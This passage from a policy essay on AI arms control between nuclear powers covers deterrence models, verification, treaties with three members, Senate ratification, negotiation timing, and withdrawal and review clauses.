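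Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023), in *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace*, found a similar effect in a more elaborate model. Two countries arm themselves each period and either divide a resource or fight over it. The winner of a war can sometimes eliminate the loser at a fixed cost. Greater patience makes disarmed peace harder to sustain if elimination is permanent. Cooperation becomes easier if the loser can eventually recover, especially when the cost of elimination is high. Between nuclear powers, that cost would include retaliation with any weapons the loser still had.

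Breaking an AI treaty would be decisive only if it threatened the rival's ability to retaliate. Letting a computer launch missiles would not do that. Better warning software might save a few minutes, but it would not destroy any of the rival's weapons.

The main AI capabilities that could undermine deterrence are outside the nuclear command system. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) lists AI that makes the ocean "transparent" to submarine hunters, AI that locates every mobile launcher, and a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the mere impression that a rival has such capabilities could have the same effect.

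Experts disagree about how likely this is. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argue that AI's ability to give one country total dominance will remain limited as long as its rivals can retaliate. The argument appears in Luisa Rodriguez's summary of their interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Pimpale (2026) replies in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large enough lead in AI could make a disarming first strike possible.

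Lalwani and Winter-Levy's condition is hard to remove. An attacker would have to find and destroy nearly everything at once, using software it could never test against the real target. But Pimpale's argument still matters for a treaty, because a government that fears such a strike will not accept limits on its own warning systems, even if the strike is unlikely to work. The political scientist James Fearon reaches a related conclusion in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), that two states can limit their arms only as far as a "war constraint" allows. For example, a country might agree to slow its warning system only if enough of its missiles would survive an attack.

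A hidden cyberattack on a rival's command system is the most worrying breach that a treaty might forbid. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes AI as a potent tool for undermining cyber defences, and malicious code can stay hidden until an attacker needs it. The threat of a response would do little to deter an attack that might prevent one. Countries can protect themselves by making retaliation less dependent on a working command network. British prime ministers, for instance, write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed.

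### Rules that states would follow anyway

A government doesn't need to be threatened into complying with a treaty if cheating would make it worse off. If complying were worth 4 to a government and letting a machine launch nuclear weapons were worth 3, it would comply even if cheating could never be detected. Most leaders probably do see cheating as the worse option, for the reasons AI Frontiers gives.

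*Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) models a government that does not know what kind of partner it has. A "complier" prefers to keep the treaty, a "violator" does not, and a "deterrable" complies only because it fears detection. Verification changes only the behaviour of a deterrable. For a ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons, most nuclear powers are probably compliers. Warning and targeting software could help them in a war, so many would be deterrables under a treaty that limited it.

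The self-interest argument has exceptions. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) presents the case that a system like Perimeter could strengthen deterrence, though it considers such systems dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Guerra, 2024) argues that even the United States could be tempted by automation, because the arms race with China has made some experts less confident that American forces could retaliate.

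Countries with secure nuclear forces, such as submarines at sea that can act without new orders, would therefore have the least reason to break a ban on machine launch. The strongest reason to break it would belong to a country with few missiles and a leader who expects to be the first target. A guarantee that its forces would survive would do more than an inspection to keep that country in the treaty.

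Guerra would write human control into American law as a step towards talks with China. The law would stay in force even if a treaty collapsed, and a future government would have to repeal it publicly.

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) centers on the worry that open societies keep their promises while closed ones cheat. Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg think this is why China wants AI treaties. They also think China is behind in advanced models and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They cite the example of Germany, whose violations of the Versailles Treaty after the First World War were well known but brought no serious consequences.

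Their argument has some force for limits on warning software. But Versailles failed because other governments did not respond to breaches, and American law does not prevent Washington from responding to one. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating, and it withheld New START data in 2023. A ban on machine launch also would not slow the development of American AI models, so China could not use it to catch up.

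### Three rivals and several outsiders

With three members, a government can't easily punish only one of the others. If Russia cheated and the United States responded by putting faster software into its warning system, the change would also affect China, even if China had complied. China might respond to the Americans, and the treaty would collapse even though only one country had broken it. Withholding data or notifications works better because a government can do that to one rival at a time.

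More members also mean more chances for a mistake to destroy the agreement. With the same 5% annual risk of a false accusation against each member, and if a single accusation ends the treaty, a treaty among three countries would have a 21% chance of lasting ten years, while one among all nine nuclear powers would have a 1% chance.

In principle, extra members could make cheating easier to detect. If two rivals each had an independent 3% chance of catching a cheat, their combined chance would be almost 6%, which is enough in the patient version of the game. But they would have to believe each other's evidence. Roberts notes that even American allies came to doubt American accusations, such as the claim that a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory bombed in 1998 was making weapons. China would probably be harder to convince than an ally.

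Countries also care less about breaches that do not threaten them. Roberts found that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance, while East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's. China might respond just as weakly to a Russian breach that mainly endangered Europe.

Smaller nuclear powers outside the treaty could give its members a reason to break it. If the treaty limited only the United States, Russia and China, India might adopt fast warning software, and China would have to choose between keeping the treaty and responding to India. American officials made a similar argument before the United States left the INF Treaty, which did not cover China's missiles. This is another reason to begin with a ban on machine launch, since China would lose very little by keeping people in charge of its own launches even if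 India did not.

### Approval in the Senate

In the United States, a formal treaty also needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) explains why some presidents have to concede more than others to win that support. Senators usually know less than the president about whether a rival can be trusted. They may suspect that a president who favours disarmament would accept a bad deal, so they look to a colleague who specialises in defence. That colleague can demand something in return for an endorsement, usually more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover.

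Other senators can still learn something from the specialist's endorsement even if they know the president gave something in return for it. In the model, the specialist knows whether the treaty is safe and would demand more to support an unsafe one, so a modest demand is a sign that the treaty is safe.

Kreps and colleagues compared four agreements with Moscow. Richard Nixon and George W. Bush, both Republicans with hawkish reputations, won approval easily. Bush's 2002 treaty took about five months to negotiate and passed with no votes against it, although it added no new verification. Jimmy Carter had more trouble with the second SALT treaty. Senator Sam Nunn wanted military spending to rise by at least 4% to 5% a year after inflation, and in December 1979 Carter announced an increase of about 4%. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and Carter gave up on ratification.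 Barack Obama won approval for New START by 71 votes to 26 after promising $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear forces.

Four cases cannot prove the theory, and relations with Moscow were worse in some of those years than in others. But the theory points to a danger for an AI treaty. If the treaty covered only command systems, senators might ask for more missile defence or better software for finding enemy launchers. Moscow did not seem to object to the spending that Carter and Obama promised, but Beijing might object if Washington promised to build systems that threaten China's ability to retaliate.

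A president could avoid the Senate by making a political commitment or an executive agreement, but the next president could drop either more easily than a ratified treaty. A ratified treaty may not last either. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty in 2002 without a Senate vote.

Changes of leadership sometimes make agreements possible. According to New Books Network, Jane Vaynman finds in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that uncertainty about a rival's politics can lead governments to formalise their informal understandings, with light monitoring. The same uncertainty may lead governments that had expected to be deceived to take a chance on an agreement with intensive checks. The American and Chinese statements on human control could become a formal agreement with light monitoring if either country began to doubt that the other's next leader would honour them.

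### Why governments wait

Governments seldom agree to control a weapon before at least one of them has it. In *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019, revised 2026), the political scientist Justin Key Canfil attributes this to secrecy. A country that is ahead hides its work so that rivals cannot copy it. The rivals hide theirs too, so the leader does not know how quickly they are catching up. By the time it finds out, both sides have the technology or soon will, and the best time for an agreement has passed. Canfil tested this argument on data about agreements since 1850 and on two cases, weather weapons and deep-sea weapon launch systems.

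A leading country wants an early agreement only if it suspects its lead will be short. War on the Rocks similarly argues that agreements to warn a rival of new AI capabilities are most plausible when neither side can be sure a lead will last. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to protect its lead through export controls, but they cite estimates that its control over key inputs, such as chip-making tools, has a half-life of five to ten years. A missile warning system may stay in service for thirty years. Canfil's reasoning would therefore favor negotiating while the United States still has something to offer.

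Governments may also wait because they don't know what they would be giving up. Wehsener and colleagues concluded that uncertainty about the benefits and risks of AI makes states less likely to join negotiations. For example, a general cannot yet know how much a neural network would improve attack assessment, and so has a reason to keep the option open. A ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons avoids much of this problem because governments can more easily judge what they would give up.

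### Whether AI moves too fast

A common objection is that AI would make any treaty obsolete before it entered into force. In an extreme version of this objection, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that military technology used to advance slowly enough for rivals to protect their ability to retaliate, but that one country might suddenly get years or decades ahead if AI automates military research.

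The main reply is Perry World House's point that armed forces absorb new technology slowly. They have to fit a new tool into their training, doctrine and routines before it gives them much advantage. An agreement reached now would therefore cover military capabilities that are still developing.

A danger arrives more slowly when it requires new hardware as well as new software. Tracking submarines would still require new sensors, but finding missile trucks might require only a better model for analysing pictures that satellites already take, and an intelligence agency could start using one within weeks. The reply from Perry World House is therefore stronger for submarines than for trucks. It is also strong for launch systems, because replacing their consoles and cables takes years.

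In *System Shocks*, Canfil finds that only some inventions that disrupt warfare also disrupt existing treaty rules. Governments sometimes hide an invention or give it up instead of using it to challenge a treaty. A rule that no computer may order a nuclear launch would apply even to software not yet invented, while a rule against "neural networks" could become useless if engineers adopted another method.

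### Leaving and revising the treaty

Withdrawal clauses make governments more willing to join a treaty, because they can leave if it starts to endanger them. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice, and New START required three. This notice gives the other members time to prepare. In an AI treaty, negotiators should base the length of the notice period on how long a rival would need to hide its missiles or retrain its crews, since the departing country might need only a day to install the software. A longer period would make the treaty safer, but fewer governments might sign it.

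A fixed end date causes a different problem. In the final year of the game, a government gains by cheating because it has no future cooperation to lose. If both governments expect this, neither has a reason to comply in the year before, and so on back to the first year. Real governments don't follow this logic so strictly, partly because they may hope for another treaty. Renewing the treaty automatically unless a member gives notice would reduce the problem.

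Regular reviews could keep the rules up to date. Roberts notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has a review conference every five years. AI changes quickly, so technical experts might need to meet every year. If each change needed a new Senate vote, the treaty would soon fall behind the technology. Negotiators could put the basic promises in the main text and the testing standards in an annex that officials could revise, much as New START let its commission make technical changes to the treaty's protocol.

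Negotiators would also have to decide what happens when members can't agree at a review. A ban on machine launch could continue. Limits on warning software are harder, because a model that is dangerous today might later prevent false alarms. If those limits expired whenever members disagreed, any government could escape them by blocking the review. If they never expired, a government might have to choose between keeping a worse warning system and leaving the treaty. Negotiators could let the limits continue by default but allow a member to use a new system once it had passed tests the other members had accepted in advance.
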